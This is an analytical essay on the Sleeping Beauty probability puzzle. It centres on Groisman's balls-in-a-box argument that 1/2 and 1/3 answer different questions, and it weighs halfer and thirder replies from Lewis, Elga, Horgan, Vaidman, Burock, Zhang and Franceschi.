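# Groisman's Balls-in-a-Box Version of the Sleeping Beauty Problem

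## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and why do its two answers seem to conflict?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and rational belief. A coin toss determines how many times experimenters wake a woman, and a drug makes her forget any earlier awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3. By 2008 they had been arguing over the puzzle in print for eight years, almost always assuming that one of the two answers had to be wrong. Berry Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, replaced the woman with a machine that puts coloured balls in a box, and argued that both answers are right because they are probabilities of different events.

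### The experiment

On Sunday the experimenters explain the whole procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and between the two awakenings they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. At every awakening they ask her for her credence that the coin landed heads.

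A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Halfers think Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and thirders think it should be 1/3. A trial is one complete run of the experiment, from the coin toss to the last awakening. A heads-awakening is an awakening in a trial where the coin landed heads, and a tails-awakening is one in a trial where it landed tails. Each trial therefore contains either one heads-awakening or two tails-awakenings.

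Elga (2000) brought the puzzle to the attention of philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. The name came from Robert Stalnaker, who had seen cases of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already published a version in 1997, in which they gave reasons for two different answers and declined to choose. Elga asked only about the first awakening, whereas Groisman's experimenter asks the question at every awakening. This difference doesn't affect Beauty's answer, since she cannot tell a first awakening from a second and has to reason the same way at both. The drug doesn't have to exist, as long as Beauty believes the experiment works this way.

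What makes the case unusual is that she is unsure of two things at once, how the coin landed and what day it is. A belief such as "today is Monday" is a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when one is, and such beliefs can stay open after every other fact is in. Suppose Beauty knew that the coin had landed tails. She would know the history of the whole experiment, with its two awakenings, and still not know which of the two she was living through. Philosophers represent this kind of uncertainty with centred worlds, where a centred world is a possible world together with a marked person and time in it. On waking, Beauty has three possibilities to consider, which Elga labelled as follows:

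- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world and differ only in which time is marked. Heads is true only in H1, so Beauty's credence in heads equals her credence in H1. The whole dispute is therefore about how she should divide a total credence of 1 among H1, T1 and T2.

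### Lewis's argument for 1/2

David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 because she knows the coin is fair. Peterson explains in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* that this step relies on the rule that credences should match real-world probabilities. Lewis added that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Ackermans (2026) calls this the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Beauty knew on Sunday that the experimenters would wake her at least once however the coin fell. When they do, she learns nothing that bears on the toss, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

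The reasoning is hard to fault if Beauty's evidence is only that the experimenters wake her at least once. That has probability 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and evidence that is equally likely on both hypotheses cannot favour either.

The trouble comes later on Monday. With 1/2 on H1, Beauty has 1/2 left for the two tails possibilities, and since they feel exactly alike to her she gives each of them 1/4. Now the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. That rules out T2. The standard Bayesian way to take in a piece of evidence is conditionalization: her new credence in a claim should be her old credence in that claim given the evidence. Her credence in heads therefore becomes

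P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Even an unequal split would push the figure above 1/2, as long as she had given Tuesday some credence. The result looks odder still because the experimenters need not toss the coin on Sunday. They will wake Beauty on Monday either way, so they could toss it on Monday night to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. A Beauty who follows Lewis, when told that it is Monday, would then conclude that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed is twice as likely to land heads as tails.

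Lewis saw this consequence and accepted it. Ackermans calls it "a bitter pill to swallow" and goes on to argue that the position is incoherent. Many philosophers grant that the position is coherent but find it implausible because of this consequence. The 2/3 alone makes the position less plausible but doesn't make it contradictory.

### Elga's two arguments for 1/3

The quickest way to reach 1/3 is to count awakenings. If the experimenters run 1,000 trials, the coin lands heads in about 500, producing about 500 heads-awakenings, and tails in the other 500 or so, producing about 1,000 tails-awakenings. About a third of all awakenings are therefore heads-awakenings. According to this argument, Beauty should have credence 1/3 at any particular awakening that it is a heads-awakening, and hence credence 1/3 in heads. Elga held that this reasoning applies equally to a single run of the experiment.

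Groisman stretched the experiment over a year to make the count more vivid. Beauty falls asleep on New Year's Eve, and the experimenters wake her on all 365 days if the coin lands tails but on only one day if it lands heads. Counting awakenings now gives 1/366 for heads, and Groisman thought this made 1/2 much harder to defend. Perhaps it does, but a halfer can find 1/366 just as hard to believe, since it means that an awakening Beauty knew was coming should make her almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. Half of all trials are also heads trials, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show why Beauty's credence should follow the share of awakenings rather than the share of trials.

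Elga's own case rests on a derivation that involves no long run at all. He begins with the two tails possibilities. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. The two are indistinguishable from the inside, and they agree on every fact about what the world is like. Even a very restricted principle of indifference, a rule that one should divide credence equally among possibilities one has no reason to rank, then requires equal credence in each. Since learning a thing should leave her with the credences she already had conditional on it,

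P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and so P(T1) = P(T2).

Next he uses the postponed toss. It should make no difference to Beauty's credence on waking whether the experimenters toss the coin before Monday's awakening or after it, so let them toss it on Monday night. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in H1 would be her credence that a fair coin, about to be tossed, will land heads. That ought to be 1/2, whatever the experimenters plan to do on Tuesday. Hence

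P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and so P(H1) = P(T1).

All three credences are therefore equal, and as they add up to 1, each is 1/3.

| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, once Beauty knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The two men agree about T1 and T2. They part over when a fair coin deserves a credence of 1/2: for Lewis it is at the moment of waking, for Elga it is after the news that today is Monday. Beauty cannot say 1/2 at both moments and update in the ordinary way. If H1 had 1/2 on waking and also made up half of the credence in Monday, T1 would have to take the other 1/2, and nothing would be left for Tuesday. (Later philosophers, the double-halfers, do say 1/2 at both moments, and pay for it by changing the rule for updating.)

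### Reflection and the worry about Bayesian reasoning

Elga's answer has its own problem, which involves the reflection principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, sums up the principle roughly as the rule that a person's current credence in a claim should equal her expected future credence in it. If you are certain that you will have a credence of 1/3 in some claim tomorrow, when you will have learned nothing new and will still be thinking clearly, you should have that credence today.

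A thirder Beauty violates this rule because her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, when she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. She also violates a looser version from van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), which requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she may come to hold. Van Fraassen's example of a violation is a weather forecaster who announces in the evening a 50 per cent chance of rain, although by his own procedures any data that could arrive overnight will bring the morning figure below 20 per cent. Beauty's only possible credence on Monday is 1/3, so her Sunday credence of 1/2 is also outside the permitted range.

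Elga accepted the clash and presented the case as a counterexample to reflection. He denied that Beauty gets new information on waking, meaning evidence that rules out a possible world she had not already ruled out. He also denied that her cognition is impaired, because on Monday the experimenters have not yet given her the drug. (A defender of reflection might answer that she cannot be sure of this on waking, since for all she knows it is Tuesday and she has already forgotten a day.) On Sunday, in his account, the time is irrelevant to whether the coin lands heads, but it becomes relevant when she wakes. Her credence in heads is then 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

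This describes the shift accurately enough, but the shift itself worried people. In Bayesian reasoning, credences change in response to evidence. If a perfectly rational person can go from 1/2 to 1/3 with no new evidence and no lapse, then conditionalization cannot fully explain how beliefs should change. Briggs describes another way the problem might threaten conditionalization. Philosophers defend both reflection and conditionalization with diachronic Dutch book arguments, which show that someone who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets over time that each seem fair to her but together guarantee a loss. If rationality does not require reflection, then an argument of this form has proved something false, which casts doubt on the same form of argument for conditionalization.

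Groisman wrote that examples like Sleeping Beauty, if left unsettled, would show the Bayesian approach to be inconsistent or incomplete, and that an inconsistent approach could not count as scientific. Elga drew the much milder lesson that self-locating belief raises at least one new question about how a rational person should update their beliefs. Elga's view seems closer to the truth, since a rule can fail for beliefs about what day it is and still work well for beliefs about coins, weather and disease.

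### Three groups of solutions

Groisman sorted the literature up to 2007 by whether Beauty receives new evidence on waking and whether her credence in heads should change. Lewis, Christopher Meacham and Roger White held that she gets no new evidence and that her credence should stay at 1/2. Elga, Lev Vaidman, Simon Saunders, Bradley Monton and Christopher Hitchcock agreed that she gets no new evidence but held that her credence should change to 1/3. Cian Dorr, Frank Arntzenius, Ruth Weintraub and Terry Horgan also defended 1/3, but they held that she does get new evidence, though it is easy to overlook.

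The last of these positions, that Beauty learns something when she wakes, is the most promising for a Bayesian, because new evidence is the ordinary reason to change a credence. Weintraub (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty: a simple solution*, argued for 1/3 from the familiar count of awakenings and completed the case by attacking the halfer's premise that Beauty learns nothing. Horgan (2007) gives the fullest statement of the position in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*. He holds that Beauty learns "I am awakened today by the experimenters". She first sets aside the fact that she is awake and assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. She then takes that fact into account, which rules out heads-and-Tuesday, when she would be asleep, and raises the other three to 1/3 each.

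Horgan and Elga disagree partly about what counts as "new information." "I am awakened today" rules out no possible world, because Beauty is also awakened on Monday in the heads world. It rules out only a time within that world, so it is not new information by Elga's definition. But their disagreement is also substantive, as White's variant of the problem shows. In this variant, each time the experimenters would have woken Beauty, they instead switch on a device that wakes her with probability c. If c is less than 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so on waking she learns that she is awake at least once. That has probability c if the coin landed heads and 2c − c² if it landed tails. A halfer who conditionalizes on it gets a credence in heads of 1/(3 − c), which is 1/2 when the device never fails, 2/5 when it works half the time, and close to 1/3 when it hardly ever works. The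 thirders' arguments give 1/3 for every value of c, and White thought that could not be right.

Horgan replied that the halfer conditionalizes on too little evidence. Beauty knows that she is awake today, which is more specific than knowing that she is awake at least once, and c cancels out when she conditionalizes on it. He added that Elga cannot give this reply because Elga denied that there is any such evidence. Whether Horgan's reply succeeds depends on whether one accepts the preliminary credences of 1/4, which Beauty never held on Sunday and has to work out by setting aside her knowledge that she is awake.

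This classification simplifies the literature. Groisman noted that White never quite endorses 1/2, and Horgan conceded that Dorr and Arntzenius are not explicit about new evidence. But these philosophers all thought that the reasoning for 1/2 contradicted the reasoning for 1/3, so one of them had to contain a mistake. Lewis accepted an answer of 2/3 on Monday to keep his answer of 1/2, Elga gave up the reflection principle, and Horgan looked for evidence that others had missed. Groisman denied that the two lines of reasoning contradict each other.

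## How does Groisman's box of balls explain the two answers?

Groisman, who worked on quantum computation at Cambridge, thought the puzzle came from a confusion about ordinary probability. He posted *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* in June 2007, revised it that October, and published it in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2008. To remove "every possible psychological/subjective aspect", he replaced Beauty, the experimenter and the drug with a machine.

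### The machine

The machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine puts one green ball in a box, and if it lands tails, the machine puts in two red balls. The machine does this a large number of times, N, and then draws one ball at random from the box.

If N is 1,000, the coin lands heads about 500 times, and the machine adds about 500 green balls. The coin also lands tails about 500 times, and the machine adds about 1,000 red balls. The machine therefore adds a green ball on about half of the tosses. But only about 500 of the 1,500 balls in the box are green, so the chance of drawing a green one is 1/3. The first figure is the number of green balls divided by the number of tosses, and the second is the number of green balls divided by the total number of balls.

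Groisman writes green ← box for "a green ball is picked out of the box" and green → box for "a green ball is put in the box". He gets the probability of picking one out from relative frequencies:

P(green ← box) ≈ N(green) / N(green + red) ≈ (N/2) / (3N/2) = 1/3.

For putting one in, he uses the fact that a green ball goes in whenever the coin lands heads (H) and at no other time. Given either event, the other is certain, so both conditional probabilities in Bayes' rule equal 1:

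P(green → box | H) × P(H) = P(H | green → box) × P(green → box), so P(green → box) = P(H) = 1/2.

Both results are correct. According to Groisman, people go wrong when they treat "put in" and "picked out" as one event. They then substitute the 1/3 from the first calculation into the second and conclude that a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/3. He calls this the core of the whole confusion. The mistake is easy to avoid with balls because the two events have different names and happen at different times. In Beauty's case, people use the same words, "the coin landed heads", for both.

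The machine adds a green ball on half the tosses, but green balls make up only a third of the box because some tosses add two balls. On average, it adds (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2) = 3/2 balls per toss, of which 1/2 is green, so the share of green balls is (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3. In the June 2007 preprint and the text he posted in 2008, Groisman mistakenly gives 1/3 as the average number of green balls added per toss. The machine never adds more than one green ball at a time, so that average must equal the probability of adding one, which is 1/2. His figure of 1/3 is the share of green balls, obtained by dividing 1/2 by 3/2. He repeats the mistake when he discusses heads-awakenings. It doesn't affect the two probabilities, but the sentence meant to reconcile them wrongly contrasts a probability of 1/2 with an average of 1/3, when both quantities are 1/2.

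### An event needs a setup

Groisman concludes from the box that, in general, a phrase like "the coin landed heads" does not fully describe an event until one adds the experimental setup, meaning the random procedure that produces the outcome. He cites a Russian probability textbook for this and rewrites his two events to include their setups. One is a green ball going into the box when the device tosses a coin, and the other is a green ball coming out when the device picks a ball from the full box. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Laureano Luna calls the general claim "Groisman's relativity".

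The two setups have different sample spaces, or sets of possible outcomes to which one assigns probabilities. The toss has two outcomes, heads and tails, while the draw has 1,500, one for each ball, and does not involve the coin again.

In a footnote Groisman adds that changing the setup is not the same as conditioning on evidence. When someone rolls an ordinary die and learns that the number is even, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The evidence rules out three of the six outcomes, but the question is still about the same roll. Going from the toss to the draw doesn't rule out any of the 1,000 tosses as the source of the ball. The probability of green is lower only because each tails toss put two balls in the box.

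Groisman thereby avoids the dispute among thirders over whether Beauty gets new evidence. In his view, there is no change of credence to explain, because 1/2 and 1/3 are credences in different propositions. He also thought basic probability theory was enough to show this, without appealing to Beauty's uncertainty about where she is in time.

A halfer can accept all of this as a claim about boxes. The controversial claim is that Beauty's question on waking has its own setup.

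### From the box back to Beauty

Groisman matches the two cases as follows.

| The box | Sleeping Beauty |
|---|---|
| The machine tosses the coin and adds one or two balls | One trial |
| A green ball | A heads-awakening |
| A red ball | A tails-awakening |
| The machine puts a green ball in: 1/2 | The coin lands heads, under the setup of coin tossing: 1/2 |
| The machine picks a green ball out: 1/3 | This awakening is a heads-awakening, under the setup of wakening: 1/3 |

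Groisman calls the random procedure the "setup of coin tossing" when we count its outcomes once per toss, and the "setup of wakening" when we count them once per awakening. If someone asks Beauty about the toss, she should answer 1/2, both on Sunday and when she wakes. If someone asks whether this awakening is a heads-awakening, she should answer 1/3. She could have worked out both numbers before she fell asleep. On this account the reflection principle still holds, because it only rules out planning to change one's credence in a single claim, and Beauty plans no such change.

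Groisman says that a credence of 1/3 does not mean Beauty has stopped believing the coin is fair. The June 2007 preprint ends with a paragraph on this point, which he later dropped. He wrote there that, under the setup of wakening, a fair coin does not require equal credences, nor do equal credences imply that the coin is fair. For example, if a biased coin lands heads two times in three, 900 trials produce about 600 heads-awakenings and 600 tails-awakenings. Beauty should then have credence 1/2 that her awakening is a heads-awakening, even though she knows that the coin favours heads.

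Speaking of a coin landing heads "under the setup of wakening" may still seem odd, because the experimenter tossed it before Beauty woke. Groisman therefore imagines that the experimenter wrote the result on a slip of paper. The probability of heads under the setup of wakening is the probability that "Heads" is written on the slip at a given awakening. If Beauty could look at the slip every time she woke, she would find "Heads" about a third of the time.

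The slip makes the 1/3 answer concrete, but it also helps the halfer's case. An experimenter who looked at the same slips once per trial would find "Heads" half the time. The frequencies differ only because Beauty and the experimenter look a different number of times. On any given day, the slip reads "Heads" exactly when the coin landed heads.

The box can also model the New Year version of the experiment if the machine adds 365 red balls for each tails. After 1,000 tosses the box holds about 500 green balls and 182,500 red ones, so the chance of drawing green is 500/183,000, or 1/366. With n red balls for each tails, the chance would be 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0 as n grows. The chance that a given toss adds a green ball is still 1/2, so by Groisman's own argument 1/2 is the right answer to the question about the toss, whatever the number of awakenings. The example therefore counts against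 the halfer view only if Beauty's question is about her awakening.

### What Beauty should pay for a bet

Thirders often defend 1/3 by asking what bets Beauty should accept. Groisman saw no conflict between this approach and his own. He wrote that the betting argument depends on how often Beauty is right relative to how often she is asked. She is asked once per awakening, so betting belongs to the setup of wakening.

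That is true of some bets. Suppose a seller offers Beauty a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. If the seller offers one at every awakening at price x, Beauty buys one ticket in a heads trial and two in a tails trial. She breaks even on average when

(1/2)(1 − x) + (1/2)(−2x) = 0, that is, when x = 1/3.

Now suppose the seller takes her order at every awakening but fills only one order per trial, so that the offer gives her no clue to the day. She buys one ticket however the coin lands, and the condition becomes

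(1/2)(1 − x) + (1/2)(−x) = 0, that is, x = 1/2.

In 1,000 trials, the first seller sells about 1,500 tickets and the second sells 1,000, and each pays out on about 500. The fair price depends on how many tickets the seller sells after tails, so betting is not specific to either setup. Groisman adds that the drug makes the separate questionings independent. The drug does keep Beauty from remembering an earlier bet, but her two bets after tails are on the same toss, so they always lose together.

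The price of 1/3 also does not show that her credence is 1/3, since both calculations above give heads a probability of 1/2. Mariolis makes this point in *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem* with a 10-dollar bet on heads, offered at every awakening. Thirders and halfers agree that the bet breaks even if the winner receives 30 dollars. If the winner receives 60, the thirder calculates an expected gain of 10 dollars and the halfer calculates 15. Mariolis holds that only the halfer's figure is correct, but the thirder has calculated the gain per bet and the halfer the gain per trial. A trial contains one and a half bets on average, so 10 dollars per bet is equivalent to 15 dollars per trial.

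Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb had already argued in 2006 that Beauty can have a credence of 1/2 and still bet as though it were 1/3. Groisman notes that they dispute the betting argument but does not answer them. If they are right, we cannot use bets to determine which credence she should have.

### Which answer does Groisman favour?

Groisman writes that the original question has two interpretations, and that the answer is 1/2 on one and 1/3 on the other. This summary sounds neutral, and *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) presents his view that way, as a finding that halfers and thirders are both right under different setups.

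Groisman is less neutral in the body of the paper. He says that the question put to Beauty implicitly assumes the setup of wakening, and that the correct answer to it is 1/3. He also says he agrees with thirders about her credence on waking. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) lists Groisman among those who find the question ambiguous, but reports that Groisman takes it to be closer to picking a ball out of the box. Zhang, a halfer, thinks it is closer to putting one in.

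Groisman is best read as a thirder who thinks that halfers have correctly answered a different question. This concedes little to Lewis, who meant 1/2 as the answer to the question the experimenters ask.

Groisman gives little reason for choosing the setup of wakening. He points out that the question concerns Beauty's credence on awakening, but the time when a question is asked does not usually change its subject. If someone asks at breakfast whether last night's toss landed heads, the question is still about the toss. The forum post *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* (2024) argues that the terminology misleads readers, who see the words "setup of wakening" and assume that a question asked on waking must be about that setup. This seems fair, since neutral labels such as "per toss" and "per awakening" would make it plain that the choice between them still needs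 an argument.

Lev Vaidman, who first drew Groisman's attention to the puzzle, had already offered one. Vaidman, in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, sets out work done with Simon Saunders that comes close to the box. They imagine that Beauty sleeps for 100 years and that the experimenters repeat the usual procedure every week, so that on waking she doesn't know which week it is. They compare this with a century in which the experimenters wake her exactly 7,827 times, in random order, with a coin placed heads up on 2,609 occasions and tails up on the other 5,218. In that case her credence in heads should plainly be 1/3. The weekly tosses would almost certainly produce nearly the same proportions, so her answer there should be nearly the same. And since every week is alike, not knowing the week should make no difference, which takes the answer back to the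 original experiment. Vaidman concluded that 1/3 is simply correct. (Critics of the box question whether a single trial can borrow its answer from many.)

Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013) later defended 1/3 in *The measure of existence of a quantum world and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*. They replace the coin with a quantum one and adopt the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own world. A world's measure of existence is the square of its amplitude, the number attached to it in the quantum state. With a fair quantum coin, each amplitude has size 1/√2, so the heads world and the tails world each have measure 1/2. Vaidman (2014) explains the argument in *Quantum Theory and Determinism*. When Beauty wakes, she may be in the heads world on Monday, the tails world on Monday or the tails world on Tuesday. Each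 possibility has measure 1/2, and she should divide her credence in proportion to these measures. Her credence in heads is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The fraction is the same as in the box, where an average of 1/2 a green ball per toss made up a third of the 3/2 balls added. Groisman and colleagues were responding to Peter Lewis, who had argued that many-worlds believers should say 1/2. Lewis compared the two tails-awakenings with a case where a second quantum coin decides whether Beauty is woken on Monday or Tuesday. Groisman and colleagues replied that the cases differ, because a second toss would divide the measure of the tails world between the two awakenings, while in the actual experiment each awakening has all of it.

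Zhang objects that the measures already add up to 1 across the two worlds, so dividing by 3/2 normalizes them a second time. He argues that there is only one toss and one split, so the heads world should keep its 1/2. Zhang counts each world once, while in the 2013 argument the tails world is counted once for each day Beauty wakes in it. Using a quantum coin still leaves the choice between counting tosses and counting awakenings.

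## Does drawing a ball from the box match waking up?

Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, just as Groisman's machine adds one ball to the box or two. Nobody disputes this part of the comparison. The problem is that the ball is drawn from a box filled over many tosses, whereas all of Beauty's awakenings come from a single toss.

### One toss and one draw

Beauty can't wake up in an earlier week than the one in which she goes to sleep. *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* uses this to argue that nobody has selected her awakening from the awakenings of many runs. The post suggests a machine that matches the experiment more closely. It tosses the coin once, adds the ball or balls to the box, and then draws one at random. After heads the box holds a single green ball, so the machine always draws green, and after tails it always draws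 red. The chance of green is therefore 1/2.

Piva and Ruffolo (2024), in *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*, simplify the box in the same way. They ask how confident one should be in heads on drawing a ball, whatever its colour, and answer 1/2. They object that Groisman's two questions belong to different sample spaces, neither of which has the structure of Beauty's experiment.

The smaller box also undermines Groisman's explanation of the puzzle. He separated "a green ball goes in" from "a green ball comes out", but with one toss a green ball comes out if and only if one went in, so the two events have the same probability. Their probabilities differ in the full box only because the ball could have come from any of the tosses.

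Thirders have a good reply, which is that one draw leaves out an awakening. After tails the machine draws one red ball and leaves the other behind, but Beauty lives through both of her tails-awakenings. A single draw fits a different experiment, in which a second toss after tails decides whether the experimenters wake her on Monday or on Tuesday, but never on both. Thirders and halfers agree on 1/2 there. (Groisman and his colleagues made much the same complaint in 2013 about Peter Lewis's quantum version.)

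Thirders therefore want the machine to draw both red balls, one after the other. Over 1,000 runs it would then make about 1,500 draws, of which about 500 would be green. Half of the runs would produce a green ball, but only a third of the draws would be green, so the answer again depends on whether we count runs or draws. The forum poster accepts this and attributes the disagreement to the words "this awakening". Thirders treat this awakening as a random pick from three possible awakenings, while halfers treat it as one from the two results of the toss. Piva and Ruffolo don't regard their own box as a solution either, because nothing in it corresponds to erasing Beauty's memory.

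### Adding more tosses

One toss gives 1/2 and a great many give 1/3. Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, works out what happens in between. He treats N tosses as one long experiment and calculates the expected share of heads-awakenings in it by finding the share for each possible set of results and averaging those shares, weighted by their probabilities. This expected share is also the chance of drawing green from a box after N tosses, because the chance of green from any particular box is its share of green balls.

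After two tosses the box holds two green balls with probability 1/4, one green and two red with probability 1/2, or four red with probability 1/4. The chance of drawing green is

(1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 0) = 5/12.

In general, if k of the N tosses land tails, the box holds N − k green balls and 2k red ones, making N + k in all. Burock's formula adds up the results for every k from 0 to N:

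P(green) = Σ [C(N, k) / 2^N] × (N − k) / (N + k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways in which k of the N tosses can land tails.

| Tosses | Chance of drawing green |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/12, or about 0.417 |
| 3 | 31/80, or about 0.388 |
| 10 | about 0.349 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3335 |

The figure tends to 1/3 because, over many tosses, the proportion of tails is almost certain to be close to a half, which makes about one ball in three green. Groisman's 1/3 is therefore correct for his box, where N is large, but it doesn't apply to a box with one toss.

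A quicker calculation seems to give 1/3 for any number of tosses. Two tosses, for example, add an average of one green ball and three balls in total. Burock calls this the wrong way to find the expected share of green balls, and he is right, since an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages. Among 400 boxes, each filled by two tosses, about 100 hold two green balls, 200 hold one green and two red, and 100 hold four red. Drawing one ball from each box gives about 167 greens in 400 draws, or 5/12. If all the boxes are tipped into a barrel, about 400 of the 1,200 balls are green, or 1/3. The results differ because drawing once from each box gives every box equal weight, even though an all-tails box holds twice as many balls as an all-heads box, while the barrel gives every ball equal weight.

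Burock thinks his result shows that the long-run argument counts against thirders, because the method that yields 1/3 in the limit yields 1/2 for a single trial. This follows if Beauty's credence should match the expected share per experiment, a condition Burock states himself. A thirder who wants to count every awakening equally is thinking of the barrel, and for the barrel 1/3 is correct even if each box held the result of only one toss.

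A full box can also give 1/2, so the number of tosses does not settle the answer. Suppose the machine keeps the balls from each toss in a separate bag. After 1,000 tosses there are about 500 bags with one green ball and 500 with two red ones. If the machine picks a bag at random and then a ball from that bag, the chance of green is 1/2. Each green ball has a chance of 1/1,000 and each red ball a chance of 1/2,000, while in Groisman's draw every ball has a chance of 1/1,500. Groisman's 1/3 depends on making all the balls equally likely. This amounts to assuming that Beauty should treat all awakenings as equally likely, and nothing in the box example justifies that assumption.

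### From one week to a century

Vaidman offered a reason in 2001 by comparing one week's experiment, a century of weekly experiments, and a century with exactly 7,827 awakenings in random order. The two centuries need to match only roughly, because an approximate figure is enough to decide between 1/3 and 1/2. A century has 5,218 weeks, and the number of heads weeks will very probably be within 100 or so of 2,609. The step from one week to a century depends on his claim that not knowing the week makes no difference.

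He concedes that the question changes slightly. In a single week the experimenters ask about the coin, but in the century they ask about *this week's* coin, which makes the question self-locating. He also concedes that the century has a counterpart to Lewis's 1/2, since the coin lands heads in half of the weeks. But he says Beauty can't use that fact because she never learns where in the sequence she is.

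Lewis would have to reject the step from one week to a century. He gives each possible sequence of tosses its ordinary probability, and he agrees that indistinguishable awakenings in the same world deserve equal credence. Together, these give Burock's numbers, with 1/2 for one week and almost exactly 1/3 for a century. Vaidman had calculated the 5/12 for two weeks long before Burock, and he presented it as a proof that Lewis's approach is inconsistent unless Lewis accepts that a second week makes a difference. Thirders avoid the problem by weighting each sequence by its number of awakenings. They give 1/6 to two heads, 1/4 to each of the mixed sequences and 1/3 to two tails, so their credence in heads for two weeks is again 1/3.

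Suppose Beauty, reasoning as Lewis does in the two-week experiment, learns that she is in the first week. Before the news, her credence that it is the first week and its coin landed heads is 5/24, and her credence that it is the first week and its coin landed tails is 7/24. Once she knows the week, her credence in heads is 5/24 divided by 12/24, which is still 5/12. A halfer therefore can't explain the difference from 1/2 by her not knowing the week. To say that the second week matters, a halfer would have to accept that an independent toss in a week she knows she is not in still moves her credence away from 1/2, which seems hard to accept.

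Another kind of halfer might divide her credence equally among the weeks, then divide each week's share equally among its awakenings, like someone who picks a bag before a ball. She would say 1/2 for any number of weeks. She would reject Vaidman's other step, which moves to 7,827 awakenings in random order, no longer grouped into weeks. But she would also have to give a heads-awakening twice the credence of a tails-awakening in the same century, although both occur and she can't tell them apart.

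### Is the draw a second experiment?

Zhang admires the box as an illustration but thinks the draw belongs to a second experiment, with a new set of probabilities created by the first. A hundred tosses make a hundred trials, but the draw is from about 150 cases, because each tails trial now appears twice. Zhang thinks Beauty should divide by the hundred trials, so he thinks her question is closer to "putting in".

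Zhang supports this with a game that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. After 100 games, a player has won about 150 (Zhang mistakenly writes 300), a third of it from heads. No one would conclude that the coin lands heads a third of the time. Zhang says thirders make this mistake by treating an outcome's weight as its probability.

The game shows that a share of a total need not be a probability. But a player who wins 2 receives one payment and has no uncertainty left, whereas Beauty after tails has two awakenings and doesn't know which one she is in. Zhang is also right that nobody in Beauty's experiment performs a second random draw. But nobody chooses at random between Monday and Tuesday either, and Zhang still gives 1/4 to each tails-awakening. A commenter on the forum post argued that "sampling" among things that all exist happens only in the observer's mind. If so,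 the lack of a real draw counts against the halfer's model as much as against the thirder's.

### Balls that leave together

Franceschi (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland*, modelled the puzzle with urns several years before Groisman's paper. His colours stand for days, not for the result of the toss. After heads, the urn receives a red ball for Monday. After tails, it receives a red ball for Monday and a green one for Tuesday. A thousand tosses produce 1,000 red balls and about 500 green ones. About 500 of the red balls come from heads, so the thirder divides 500 by the total of 1,500 and gets a probability of 1/3 for heads.

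Franceschi disputes the count of 1,500 balls. Beauty cannot have one tails-awakening without also having the other, so in his model nobody can draw one tails ball without its partner. He concludes that the pair is a single object and each ball in it only a part, so adding heads balls to tails balls mixes whole objects with parts. Counting only whole objects gives 1,000, half of them from heads, so the answer is 1/2. He also holds that repeating the experiment leaves the odds on each drawing the same as after one toss, which is in effect the method of picking a bag first.

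After Groisman's paper appeared, Franceschi's *A Two-Sided Ontological Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem* developed the idea into a "hyper-entanglement urn", in which removing one tails ball also removes its partner at the same moment. By then Franceschi accepted both answers. The probability of heads is 1/3 if one counts the balls by colour, and 1/2 if one counts each linked pair as one object. He considered this close to Groisman's view, except that putting in and picking out are no longer distinct, because a pair enters and leaves together.

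The link reflects the fact that a Beauty who has one tails-awakening is certain to have both, whereas in Groisman's full box one can draw one red ball from a toss and never draw the other. But Franceschi's linked balls are drawn together, which gives only one occasion to ask about the coin, while Beauty is asked at each of two awakenings, a day apart. His urn therefore has the halfer's way of counting built into it, just as Groisman's box has the thirder's.

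### Grumpy's telephone

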